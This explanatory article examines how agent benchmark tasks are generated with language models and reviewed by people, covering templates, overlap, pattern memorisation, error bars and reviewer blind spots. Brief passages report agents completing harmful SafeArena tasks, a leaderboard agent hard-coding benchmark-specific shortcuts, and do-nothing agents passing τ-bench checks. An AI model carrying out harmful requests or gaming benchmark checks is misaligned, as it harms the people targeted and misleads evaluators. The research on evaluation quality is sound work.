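# Writing agent benchmark tasks with language models and human review: repeated wording, memorisation and instruction diversity

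## Agent tasks, seed tasks and templates

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It might read a web page, click a link or fill in a form, read the result, and continue until it finishes or reaches its step limit. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, consider a system more of an agent the more complicated its environment is and the less human supervision it needs. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each marked pass or fail. The main result is the success rate, the percentage of tasks that the agent completes.

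Writing such tasks by hand is slow, so many designers write a few, have a language model generate many more, and have people filter the results. The generated tasks can be similar in their wording or in what they require the agent to do, and an agent that has seen the pattern before can score well without the skill the designers wanted to test.

### The parts of a task

Every task has an instruction that tells the agent what to do, a starting state, and a check that decides success. Task 107 of WebArena is an example. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of working mock websites, such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site, with 812 tasks to carry out on them. The software company ServiceNow later audited the tasks and reissued them as WebArena-Verified. In ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the instruction for Task 107 begins: "Get the monthly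 count of successful orders from May to December 2022." A second sentence specifies the answer's format, a list that pairs each month with a count.

The starting state is the mock shop's administration panel and the contents of its database. Scripts reset the site between runs, so every agent starts with the same orders.

Task 108, where the same question covers January to May 2023, shows the check most clearly. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the stored answer as 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5 orders, and its sample response mixes "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The check converts every month to its full name in lower case before comparing, so abbreviations don't matter, but a single wrong count would fail the task. It does not matter how the agent found the numbers. Zhou and colleagues wanted checks that accept any valid route, and for tasks that change something, their programs inspect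 the site afterwards. If the instruction was to post a question about cars to the New York forum, the program fetches the newest post and checks it for the right forum and words.

### Why thirty tasks are too few

Stopping at thirty good tasks creates a statistical problem, though even that many can be a lot of work. The 130 tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) took at least 1,000 hours of human labour, including the scoring scripts.

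In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. If the n tasks are independent, a success rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors. At a success rate of 50%, the margin with thirty tasks is 18 percentage points either way. WebArena's 812 tasks are not all independent, but if they were, the margin would be 3.4 points.

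The formula is also unreliable for small sets of tasks. An agent that completes 20 tasks out of 20 gets a margin of error of zero, even though it could still fail other tasks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations with a known true rate and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For the agent that completed all 20 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

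Running the same thirty tasks repeatedly has limited benefit. Anthropic runs several attempts at each task, which it calls trials, because a model's output varies from run to run. Repeated trials remove only this noise within a task, not the variation between tasks. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from zero to one, and even unlimited trials cut the variance by only two thirds. With thirty tasks, the margin of error would still be about ten points either way, and reducing it further would take more tasks.

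### From seed task to variant

WebArena shows one common way to create agent tasks. Zhou and colleagues explored the sites, then wrote the tasks themselves. Each author looked for a request that needed more than one or two actions and had something unusual about it, such as "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one". Such a request is a seed task, meaning a task, usually written by a person, from which a designer makes others. The author then turned it into a template by replacing the parts that could change, here the two site names, with slots, and supplied several sets of values. Filling the slots produces a variant, a term that also covers a reworded seed task. Tasks 107 and 108 are variants of one template, with slots for the first month, the last month, the year and the answer format.

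WebArena's 812 tasks were made from 241 templates, an average of 3.3 tasks per template. A template's fixed wording, including any mistakes, appears in every task made from it. The worked example in ServiceNow's *Updating WebArena-Verified Data* is a template that begins "Telll me the grand total of invoice", and two tasks in the original WebArena have the same misspelling.

Language models had a small part in this, as the authors could give ChatGPT an overview of a site and ask it for ideas. By 2026 the model may do much more of the writing. In *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of web tasks in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. They wrote 30 tasks for each of six websites and had Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 expand them into 75 text templates per site, plus 50 templates with images for each of three sites. A program filled the slots with data from each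 site, and people then carried out every task to confirm that it was clear and possible. The 180 hand-written tasks became 600, or 3,000 counting each language separately.

A candidate is a generated task that has not yet passed filtering and review, and most candidates may fail. For example, the pipeline in *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of whether embodied agents can keep track of what others know, needed about 13 attempts for every task it kept. A raw candidate cost $0.74 to generate, and an accepted task cost $9.70.

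The extra tasks may add less precision than their number suggests, because a variant is somewhere between a new task and another trial of the old one. If all the variants of each WebArena template succeeded or failed together, the 812 tasks would carry about as much information as 241, and the margin of 3.4 points would grow to about 6.3. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term to the usual formula to account for how far related tasks succeed and fail together. The corrected error was three times as large as the naive one on one reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents break EU law, applies the same correction because it expands 60 original requests into 600.

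An agent that completes one variant of a WebArena template may fail others. Zhou and colleagues plotted results for 61 templates, and GPT-4 completed every variant of only four. Often it completed just one. But GPT-4's best success rate was only 14.41%, so its results are weak evidence of how much newer agents' success varies within a template. The top score on the Steel.dev leaderboard, from February 2026, is 74.3%. The paper behind ServiceNow's release, *WebArena Verified*, reports averages by template alongside confidence intervals.

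Some designers avoid templates altogether. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues that templates tend to bring in "redundant and incremental variations", so people wrote all 231 of its goals by hand. Each goal appears on six versions of the websites, so the total of 1,386 tasks still overstates how many different things the agent has to do.

### Three kinds of overlap

Two tasks can be alike in wording, meaning or the steps they require, and they can be alike in any one of these ways without the other two.

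Lexical overlap is the share of words or word sequences that two instructions have in common. "Order the books by price" and "Order the books by Friday" share four of their five words. The first means sorting a list, which may take one click on a column heading, while the second means buying the books, which involves adding them to a basket, entering an address and paying. A program that counted shared words would rate them as nearly the same task.

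Semantic overlap is closeness in meaning, regardless of wording. A user could write "Cancel my dentist appointment" or "Call off Tuesday's dental check-up" to get the same outcome, though the two instructions share no words. The steps can also differ, since they depend on the starting state. An agent that starts on the clinic's booking site opens the appointment and presses a button, while one that starts in a mailbox has to find the clinic's last message, write a reply and send it.

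Structural overlap is similarity in the sequence of actions or tool calls. For example, one template in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) yields an instruction to find which of several similar emails from Priya Patel mentions a certain project code, and to star that email. The agent searches, opens the results one after another, reads a detail that the list does not show, and presses a button. "Put a tent under two kilos on my wish list" requires the same sequence in a shop that gives weights only on the product pages, though the two instructions share neither words nor subject.

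Variants of one template often overlap in all three ways, but not always. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" come from the same WebArena template (forking a repository means making one's own copy of it). The first requires a single fork, while the second requires the agent to find all of Facebook's repositories and fork each one. Zhou and colleagues expected such differences. They consider variants similar mainly in what the user wants, and much less in how the agent achieves it. The number of templates is therefore a poor measure of how many different procedures a benchmark tests.

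### Pattern memorisation

Pattern memorisation is when an agent succeeds because it has seen the same wording, template or layout before, and does worse when that wording, template or layout changes. Suppose an agent has learned from other variants that "monthly count of successful orders" means opening a certain report and setting a date filter. It will do well on Task 107, Task 108 and any other range of months, but it may fail when asked how many sales went through each month, or when the shop moves the report to another menu.

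Memorising an exact answer is cruder than memorising a pattern. An agent that has stored the figures 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5 passes Task 108 without opening the shop, but the stored figures don't help it with Task 107. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Refilling old templates with new slot values, such as names and dates, defeats a lookup table but is weak protection overall because it doesn't prevent pattern memorisation from working.

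An agent can also depend on a pattern without learning it in training. When Kapoor and colleagues examined the WebArena leaderboard in 2024, an agent called STeP led it with a success rate of 35.8%. Its developers had written routines specifically for WebArena's tasks. For example, STeP reached a user's profile on the mock forum by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This works for every user name but would fail if the site changed its addresses. The design suited the developers' aim of building reusable routines for tasks known in advance, but it makes the 35.8% a poor guide to how STeP would perform on other websites.

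An agent can also fail on new wording because the wording is hard to follow. Five graduate students attempted 170 WebArena tasks, each from a different template, and completed 78%. Half of their failures were misreadings (such as giving a distance when the question was about time), incomplete answers or half-finished jobs, none of which memorised templates would explain. Agents have had similar trouble. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* release notes describe agents disagreeing about what "full address" meant in a question about airports near Niagara Falls. A drop in an agent's score after rewording therefore proves little by itself and should be compared with the drop for an agent that had no exposure to the old wording. If both scores drop equally, the new wording is harder.

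*MAG* (2026) divides WebArena tasks into training and test sets task by task, so 159 of the 174 test tasks share a template with a training task. The other 15 come from held-out templates, which have no variants in the training set. After reinforcement learning on the training tasks, one model completed 13.8% of the test tasks with familiar templates but only 1 of the 15 with held-out templates. It had also completed 1 of those 15 before the training. GPT-5.5, without this training, completed 36.5% of the tasks with familiar templates and 7 of the 15 with held-out ones, so nothing suggests that the held-out tasks were harder. One would expect this pattern if the trained model had memorised templates. But 1 in 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 30%, and *MAG* calls the held-out set too small for firm conclusions.

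Few benchmarks show how well an agent would do if the same abilities were tested with unfamiliar tasks and wording. Kapoor and colleagues classed eight of the benchmarks they surveyed as tests of a whole domain, such as web browsing, and found only one whose designers had held back separate tasks or said they would. WebArena has no held-out set.

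## How language models turn seed tasks into new ones

An agent can only memorise a pattern that recurs, and how often patterns recur in a benchmark depends a lot on how its designers generated the tasks. Their methods differ mainly in what they put in the prompt, which may be a few existing tasks, a list of rules, an invented user, or a finished instruction to reword. Each method introduces repetition at a different point.

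### A growing pool of instructions

Many later recipes resemble a loop that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, built to make training data. Their generator was the original GPT-3, which simply predicts text and had no training in following instructions. The plan was to have GPT-3 write instructions with answers, and then to train it on its own output. The loop works like this:

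1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. These formed the starting pool.
2. In each round, a program drew eight instructions from the pool and put them in the prompt as examples. Six came from the human-written seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output. GPT-3 then generated new instructions.
3. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels, and all others. The prompt for this step contained 31 seed instructions, already sorted.
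4. GPT-3 wrote an input and an output for each instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the label first. When it wrote the input first, it favoured one label: asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, it mostly produced correct ones.
5. A program compared each new instruction with every instruction in the pool, using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. An instruction entered the pool only if all its scores were below 0.7. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, instructions of extreme length, and outputs that merely repeated the input.
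6. The next round drew its examples from the enlarged pool.

The final pool contained 52,445 instructions and 82,439 input-output pairs. Training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human-written data, scored 40.8.

Repetition enters this loop through the 175 seeds. They fill six of the eight places in every prompt, however large the pool becomes, so each seed appears about once in 29 rounds. The tens of thousands of generated instructions share the other two places, which Wang and colleagues included to promote diversity, but the seeds still have most of the influence in the final rounds.

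The filter rejects near-copies, but it compares only wording. It would accept both of the earlier requests to cancel a dental appointment. "Order the books by price" and "Order the books by Friday" mean different things but score 0.8, so it would reject whichever came second.

This also weakens the evidence that the output was varied. Wang and colleagues found that many generated instructions had little overlap with their closest seed, but they measured overlap with ROUGE-L again, after a filter had already removed every high score. A reworded seed would also look new on this measure. For a more informative check, they extracted the main verb and its object from each instruction where a parser could find them. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the set.

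Benchmark designers later adopted the loop's main parts: seeds in the prompt, a large batch of candidates, and a filter. Errors, however, do more harm in a benchmark than in training data. When one of the researchers inspected 200 generated instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct. A model can still benefit from training on such data. In a benchmark, a wrong stored answer means that every agent that solves the task correctly is marked wrong.

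### Questions from a few domain seeds

In *VeriWeb*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated long research questions for web agents from a small batch of seed instructions chosen for each of five domains, such as finance or the arts. They told the model that it was a professional dataset designer and asked it for ten tasks in one domain. The prompt listed the properties they wanted, including several steps of research, a single checkable answer and "a degree of innovation and diversity". It also included three reference tasks from the domain and one example question, which asked which science Nobel laureate of 2019 to 2024 had published the most papers in the five years before the award, and then for six facts about that person and their work.

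People read the candidates and kept those that were clear, meaningful and feasible. Given a second prompt, the model then split the tasks, five at a time, into subtasks with their own answers. A program discarded badly formatted tasks and tasks with too few subtasks. A language model then reviewed each remaining task three times, and the task had to pass every time. Both the generator and the reviewer were GPT-4.1 at first and GPT-5 later. Annotators carried out the surviving tasks by hand and recorded their steps. The finished benchmark has 302 tasks, with an average of 4.3 subtasks each.

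The reviewing model was instructed to reject duplicates, but only within each batch. Two nearly identical tasks from different batches would never appear in the same prompt. A person might have noticed them, although the listed selection criteria don't mention similarity.

A more serious kind of repetition is in the structure of the tasks. In one example, the agent lists all films that earned over a billion dollars, then finds the one with the highest rate of return, that film's highest award, and the city of the award. The Nobel question has the same structure, in which the agent collects a set, ranks it, and looks up details of the top-ranked item. *VeriWeb* reports that first subtasks generally call for a broad search and later ones for a deep search. This pattern was regular enough that the team could test breadth across the whole benchmark by scoring only the first subtask of each task.

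An agent that had learned this structure would start many of the tasks with a sensible plan. Such a plan was not enough in 2025, when the best system completed only 10.3% of the tasks. The shared structure could matter more for stronger agents, which fail less often at searching.

### New values, then new wording

Slot filling, which produced WebArena's variants, gives designers more control. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) combined it with rewording in *MacAgentBench*, which tests agents that operate a Mac. They adapted 63 seed tasks from an older benchmark and wrote 110 new ones, then dropped four whose checks were unreliable. They turned each of the remaining 169 seeds into four variants, for a total of 676 tasks.

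The first stage changes the values in a task, such as file names, dates and text. For example, an instruction to create a note called "Meeting Notes" might instead ask for one called "Project Summary" with different contents. The designers update the task's setup and checking scripts to match. In the second stage, a language model rewords the instruction without changing its goal, and people check every rewording against the original meaning.

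This method is safe because each variant reuses a check that already works. The language model adds no new goals for the agent, and the four variants of a seed usually need the same steps in the same application.

Fu and colleagues do not break success down by variant, but their results allow an estimate. They report how often an agent succeeded on at least one of four attempts and how often it succeeded on all four. Every figure for these two measures is a multiple of 1/169, as one would expect if the four "attempts" were single runs on the four variants of each seed.

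On this reading, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in an agent program called OpenClaw, completed at least one variant for 144 of the 169 seeds and all four variants for 99. It therefore completed some variants and failed others for 45 seeds, or 27%. GPT-5.4 in the same program had mixed results on 75 seeds, or 44%. So success often differs between variants of one seed. The new wording, the new values or the usual variation between runs may explain this, but the figures can't show which.

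The same results show that four variants of a seed provide less information than four separate tasks would. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73.7% of all 676 tasks. If the variants were unrelated, it should have completed all four for about 29% of seeds and none for under 1%, but it completed all four for 59% and none for 15%. With a clustered standard error, the margin of error is between 5.5 and 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 if the tasks were independent. The 676 tasks therefore give about as much precision as 230 to 250 independent ones.

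### Drafting to written criteria

A designer can also give the model a standard to meet, as Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) did in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, AFTER, uses 382 office and engineering tasks to test whether agents benefit from "skills", written procedures for work such as editing spreadsheets or querying databases. The researchers adapted 56 tasks from public sources and wrote 38 themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the other 288.

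Each draft was scored and rewritten until it met eight criteria. The instruction had to be clear, require its assigned skill, and suit the professional role, such as project manager or data scientist. It could not give away the answer. The software had to be easy to install, all materials had to come with the task, and repeated runs had to give consistent results. The check had to reject empty, constant and random outputs. Two of the researchers then reviewed every task against the same criteria, which took each of them about 32 hours, or five minutes per task.

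These eight criteria address whether the answers are right, which Wang and colleagues left open. But each criterion applies to one task at a time, so a draft could meet all eight and still be the same as a task already in the set, with a different company name. The revision could even make tasks more alike, since it pushes every draft towards one standard of clarity and realism.

Overlap between tasks would be especially harmful in AFTER because of how it divides them. Within each combination of role and skill, half the tasks are used to improve the skill's written procedure, a quarter are for validation and a quarter are for the final test. If Claude wrote two similar spreadsheet tasks for project managers, one could be used to improve the procedure and the other to test it. An improvement on the test would then partly reflect familiarity with the similar task.

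Some results are evidence against heavy overlap between the practice and test tasks. Belikova and colleagues had several systems rewrite skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations after practice on a single task. With one system, EvoSkill, the share of checks passed rose by 14.9 points on the practice tasks but fell by 2.7 points on the test tasks. If the test tasks were close copies of the practice tasks, much of the gain should have carried over. This evidence covers only three of the 22 skills, and with so few practice tasks, a near-duplicate elsewhere in the set could easily go unnoticed.

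### Chains of small subtasks

Language models have trouble writing long tasks that are possible to complete. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked a model to write long desktop tasks in one go and kept those that an agent could complete. Only 11% of the tasks meant to take 20 to 30 actions passed this check. To solve this, *AgentSynth* had the model write one small step at a time.

The process starts with a persona, a short description of an imaginary user such as "a senior student at Kentucky Wesleyan College". GPT-4.1 receives the persona and a screenshot of the desktop, and proposes a subtask the user might do in at most five actions. An agent attempts the subtask, and another model checks the result from screenshots. If the agent completed only part of it, a further model rewrites the subtask to describe what the agent achieved. GPT-4.1 then receives the history and a new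 screenshot, and proposes a follow-up that depends on the earlier steps. After six subtasks, a model merges them into one instruction.

The student's chain begins with a search for the college's 2024 academic calendar and ends with a reminder for graduation day. Xie and colleagues make six tasks from it. Level 1 is the first subtask alone, level 2 is a summary of the first two, and so on up to level 6. Because each chain produces six tasks, a chain that costs about $0.60 works out at about $0.10 per task, and the dataset's more than 6,000 tasks come from about a thousand chains.

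The method produces difficult tasks from easy steps. An agent using GPT-5.1 completed 62% of tasks at level 1 and 14% at level 6. But the levels of one chain are closely related. The last five of the student's six tasks all require finding the same graduation date, and completing level 6 involves doing nearly everything in level 5.

Sometimes a subtask adds no new step. In a chain for a climate-conscious teenager, the fifth subtask is to enter two numbers in a spreadsheet, select them and start creating a pivot table. The sixth is to select data in the spreadsheet and start creating a pivot table, so the level 5 and level 6 tasks differ only in wording. The published list for this persona also has a seventh entry identical to the sixth, which may be a printing error.

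Personas are meant to make the chains differ, and they do vary the subject, but they seem to have less effect on the steps. For example, the teenager takes notes on fossil fuel investments in Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, probably because it was on the desktop in the screenshot. The prompt for a new chain includes the instruction to "be creative and come up with diverse tasks" but no tasks from other chains, so the model has no record of what it has already proposed to a similar user.

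Xie and colleagues had people rate 100 of the tasks. The raters found 91% feasible and realistic and 94% relevant to the persona. The raters were not asked whether any task resembled another in the set.

### Why the output comes out alike

The most direct cause of repetition is copying from the prompt. A language model generates a plausible continuation of its prompt, so if it is given three research questions that each rank a group and ask about the winner, it is likely to write a fourth of the same kind. *VeriWeb* asks for ten tasks at once, which lets the model avoid repeating earlier tasks in the batch but also gives it more examples of the same pattern to continue. In a chain of subtasks, the history has a similar effect because the next subtask has to build on it.

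Another cause lies in how developers train chat models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training shifts the chat model towards answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. If the original model gives an answer y the probability p(y), the reward is r(y) and the penalty has strength β, the ideal result of this training is a model that gives y a probability proportional to

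p(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Now suppose that people slightly prefer text that feels familiar. The reward then consists of the answer's real quality q(y) plus a bonus for typical text, α log p(y), and the expression becomes

p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β).

The exponent is greater than one, so common answers become more common even when they are no better. For example, three equally good ideas for a task might have original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is two, and training changes these probabilities to about 78%, 20% and 2%.

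In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave this explanation and tested its main assumption. They compared answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that raters tended to score an answer as more helpful when a model without preference training assigned it a higher probability. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how much of the sameness in generated tasks comes from it.

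The variety Wang and colleagues found in 2022 may be a poor guide to current practice, because the GPT-3 model they used had no preference training. The later agent benchmarks used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are far better at writing valid tasks but have all had training of this general kind.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give reasons to doubt that using several models helps much with this. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, each with many possible good answers, and studied more than 70 language models. In the main experiment, they had each model answer the same request 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. They then measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

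In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for the pairs compared. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

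Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and language models used as judges matched the human judgements less closely on answers that people disagreed about. This matters for benchmark design because a model that reviews candidate tasks may favour conventional ones for the same reason that another model wrote them.

A request for a metaphor gives a model much less to work with than a prompt containing a persona, a screenshot and a list of rules, so these figures don't transfer directly to agent tasks. Xie and colleagues came closer to a direct test by rebuilding their dataset with four different generators. An agent using GPT-5.1 completed between 56% and 62% of the level 1 tasks, whichever model had written them. They suggest that stronger generators "may produce harder or more diverse tasks". With 50 tasks per level, however,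 the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the differences could be due to chance. Success rates also don't show how varied the tasks in each set are, which would require comparing the tasks themselves.

### New tasks or new wording

Two benchmarks with the same number of tasks can contain very different numbers of separate goals, depending on how the tasks were made. The table gives the maximum number of separate goals each set could contain, assuming no two seeds, drafts or chains match.

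| Source | Generated items | What a new item adds | Most separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 52,445 instructions | A new request, or an old one in new words | 52,445 |
| *VeriWeb* | 302 tasks | A new question with its own answer | 302 |
| Fu and colleagues | 676 tasks | New values and new wording | 169 |
| Belikova and colleagues | 288 drafted tasks | A new scenario with its own files and check | 288 |
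| Xie and colleagues | Over 6,000 tasks | Usually one more step in the same chain | About 1,000 |

Slot filling with rewording is the only method certain to add no new goals, but its designers can identify exactly which tasks are related. The 302 questions in *VeriWeb* and the 288 drafts in AFTER probably include more distinct goals than the 676 Mac tasks, but nobody has labelled which of them are closely related. Without those labels, researchers cannot calculate a clustered standard error, and related tasks can end up in both the training and test sets.

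## What human reviewers check and what they miss

Designers who use a language model to write tasks usually rely on human reviewers to remove the bad ones. Reviewers are good at spotting tasks that cannot work, but they are much less likely to notice that a task repeats another or will be too easy for agents, because neither fault is obvious from reading the task by itself.

### How people wrote and reviewed SafeArena

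*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tests whether web agents carry out harmful requests, using 500 tasks on modified copies of four WebArena sites. The team wrote 150 harmful tasks by hand, 30 for each of five kinds of harm, including misinformation and harassment. They paired each with a safe task that has similar phrasing and calls for similar skills. For example, one harmful task is to send the shop owner a threat through the contact form, and the paired safe task is to send "Thank you for the discount!"

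The twins help to distinguish an agent's caution from a lack of skill. Tur and colleagues take only the safe tasks that an agent completed, and report the percentage for which it did not complete the harmful twin. An agent therefore gets no credit for leaving a harmful task undone if it did not complete the safe version.

GPT-4o-Mini helped to write the other 200 tasks, again in pairs. For each new pair, the model received several hand-written pairs, a kind of harm, a website and the actions available there. It had to write the pair and the data for the automatic check. An instruction headed "VERY IMPORTANT" required a template different from those in the examples. But the examples were all hand-written, so the prompt did not prevent the model from using the same new template twice.

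People then went through the model's output to confirm that the harmful task was harmful and the safe one safe, and created any products or pages that the tasks needed. They also verified the stored answers by checking the web addresses and reading the checking code. Three of the authors then divided all 500 tasks evenly, including the hand-written ones, and each flagged anything ambiguous in their share. All three discussed the flagged tasks and changed them where necessary, but only one of them reviewed each unflagged task.

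Tur and colleagues judged variety by inspection. They found the generated harmful tasks to be of "sufficiently high quality and diversity", but gave no measure or threshold for this.

The published examples give some reason for doubt. One safe task is to add a smart watch to the shop, in stock, blue, in size "uni-size", for $769.99. Another is to add organic coffee beans, in stock, black, in size "uni-size", also for $769.99. A gardening kit in the same sentence is priced at $20. The price is high for coffee, but the task is valid on its own because the agent can fill in every field and a program can confirm the result. It looks like a copy only when read alongside the watch task.

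The harmful and safe tasks in a pair are also less alike than their wording suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed a harmful task that involved renaming a product but failed the safe version. The shop listed products alphabetically, and the agent had to scroll to find the product in the safe task. A reviewer who compared only the instructions would miss this difference in difficulty, because it comes from the starting state.

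### What a valid task requires

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions that reviewers should look for. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that an agent that passes the task's check has succeeded at the task.

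Well-known benchmarks violate both conditions. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the check only confirms that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast programs for graphics chips, violates outcome validity. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape, which inflated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

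Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its ten questions on task validity include whether the environment resets between tasks, whether the agent can access the stored answers, and whether a scripted solution passes. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. Some of these problems arose after release, so no earlier review could have found them. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because the websites they used had changed.

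None of the ten questions is about whether a task repeats another. The definition of task validity does cover this problem, since an agent that solves a task by recalling a template doesn't need the capability being tested. But a reviewer can't tell from the task whether the agent has seen the template before.

### Stricter reviews

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) included a generated task only if two annotators, drawn from a pool of seven, independently accepted it. The benchmark has 900 tasks for teams of agents and tests, for example, whether an agent keeps to a rule it was given when the others pressure it. People wrote 39 of the tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash drafted the other 861. Before human review, each draft went through up to five rounds of criticism generated with a second prompt, and a program then checked its format.

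The annotators judged the format, whether the scenario was plausible, whether real teams of agents would be connected in that way, and whether the task tested only the intended failure. About 10% of the drafts needed correction, most commonly for missing fields and inconsistent connections between agents. The missing fields are odd because the program had already checked for required fields. Mazumder and colleagues also report that annotators agreed with each other 87.5% of the time when labelling what agents did in test runs, but this figure doesn't measure how consistently people accepted or rejected tasks.

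Running the task can reveal faults that two careful readers would miss. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *CUA-SWE* for 105 tasks in which agents repair software, partly by operating it on screen. A language model starts from a seed and writes the instruction, the faulty program, a correct repair, several incomplete repairs and the tests. People check that the instruction is clear and that the fault is visible on screen, and the model revises the task using their comments. The tests must then accept the correct repair and reject the faulty program and every incomplete repair.

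One of these tasks is to repair a date field. Clearing the field should remove the selected date, but typing an invalid date should leave the old selection in place. The tests must reject an incomplete repair that clears the selection in both cases. A person reading the tests could easily miss that they accept this repair, but running them on it would show whether they do.

*CUA-SWE* also includes related tasks on purpose. After trial runs with agents, the model writes easier or harder versions of a task, and each version goes through the same review. The designers record the seed and family of every task. Nine of the 20 mobile app tasks belong to one family, about scheduling on a wall chart, and the other 11 each belong to a different family. An agent could therefore score 45% on mobile tasks by mastering one app, or 55% without solving any scheduling tasks. The family labels reveal this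 imbalance and make it possible to cluster standard errors by family.

### Why repetition escapes a task-by-task review

Reviewers have to read each task once to find broken ones. AFTER's reviewers needed five minutes per task, so one person would take about 42 hours to review 500 tasks. To find repetition, reviewers have to compare tasks in pairs, and 500 tasks form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. Even at ten seconds per pair, comparing them all would take nearly 350 hours.

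Reviewers can notice some repetition from memory, but dividing the tasks among them makes this harder. If SafeArena's three reviewers split the tasks at random, only about a third of all pairs of tasks went to the same person. In AgentCollabBench, with two annotators drawn at random from seven for each task, about half of the pairs had a reader in common. Even someone who read both tasks in a pair would have to remember one instruction while reading the other, perhaps hundreds of tasks later. The people who checked rewordings for MacAgentBench compared each one with its original, but only to confirm that it kept the same meaning.

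A program can choose which pairs of tasks people should read. Mazumder and colleagues scored pairs of generated tasks for shared wording and, using embeddings, for shared meaning. One pair scored above 0.90 for wording and three did for meaning. People read these pairs and concluded that the tasks tested different behaviour. The result does not depend much on the wording threshold, since 99% of the pairs scored below about 0.52.

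The program compared tasks only within groups that had the same subject area, pattern of connections between agents and level of complexity. It therefore checked 8,791 of the 370,230 possible pairs, or 2.4%. This was reasonable because the prompts within a group were most alike. But if Gemini reused a scenario with a different pattern of connections, the audit would not have found it.

Reviewers could also see every task beside its nearest neighbours, even when no pair exceeds a threshold. Showing five neighbours for each of 500 tasks would require 2,500 comparisons, or about seven hours at ten seconds each. The audit by Mazumder and colleagues was similar but showed people only the few flagged pairs. For SafeArena, the display would have to exclude each task's twin, which would otherwise be one of the five neighbours.

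Some evidence suggests that people notice more when they see two items together. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked 16 language researchers to compare human-written and generated test items side by side. They concluded that the comparison exposed small flaws in the human-written items that readers might otherwise have missed. The participants were judging how well each item followed the guidelines, so it remains untested whether a similar display would help people find repetition.

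Designers can also plan the variety of a benchmark before any tasks are written. *BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to list parameters for a benchmark about scheduling meetings, such as the number of participants and the number of days. Code then sampled values from the planned ranges, so the designers could see which kinds of meeting the 2,000 tasks covered. This prevents the tasks from bunching on any listed parameter, but not on features that nobody listed, and the goal of every task is still to find a meeting time.

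Butt and colleagues also used GPT-4o for much of the item-by-item review, and compared its judgements with two human annotations on 50 items from each of two benchmarks. On the scheduling benchmark, it matched the human judgement of clarity for 96% of items. On a benchmark of long writing tasks with many constraints, it correctly judged whether all the constraints could be met together for only 76% of items. A model can therefore do some of the review, but its judgements are least reliable where a task's requirements might conflict.

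### Valid tasks that are too easy

A task can pass every check above and still be easier than one a person would have written. Gill and colleagues tested this with two human-written reading tests, CondaQA, which covers negation, and DROP, which covers quantities. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions for the same kind of passages, along with small edits that change the right answer. At first the model followed the original instructions for human writers poorly, so they revised the prompts repeatedly, and one author judged 16 outputs for each promising version.

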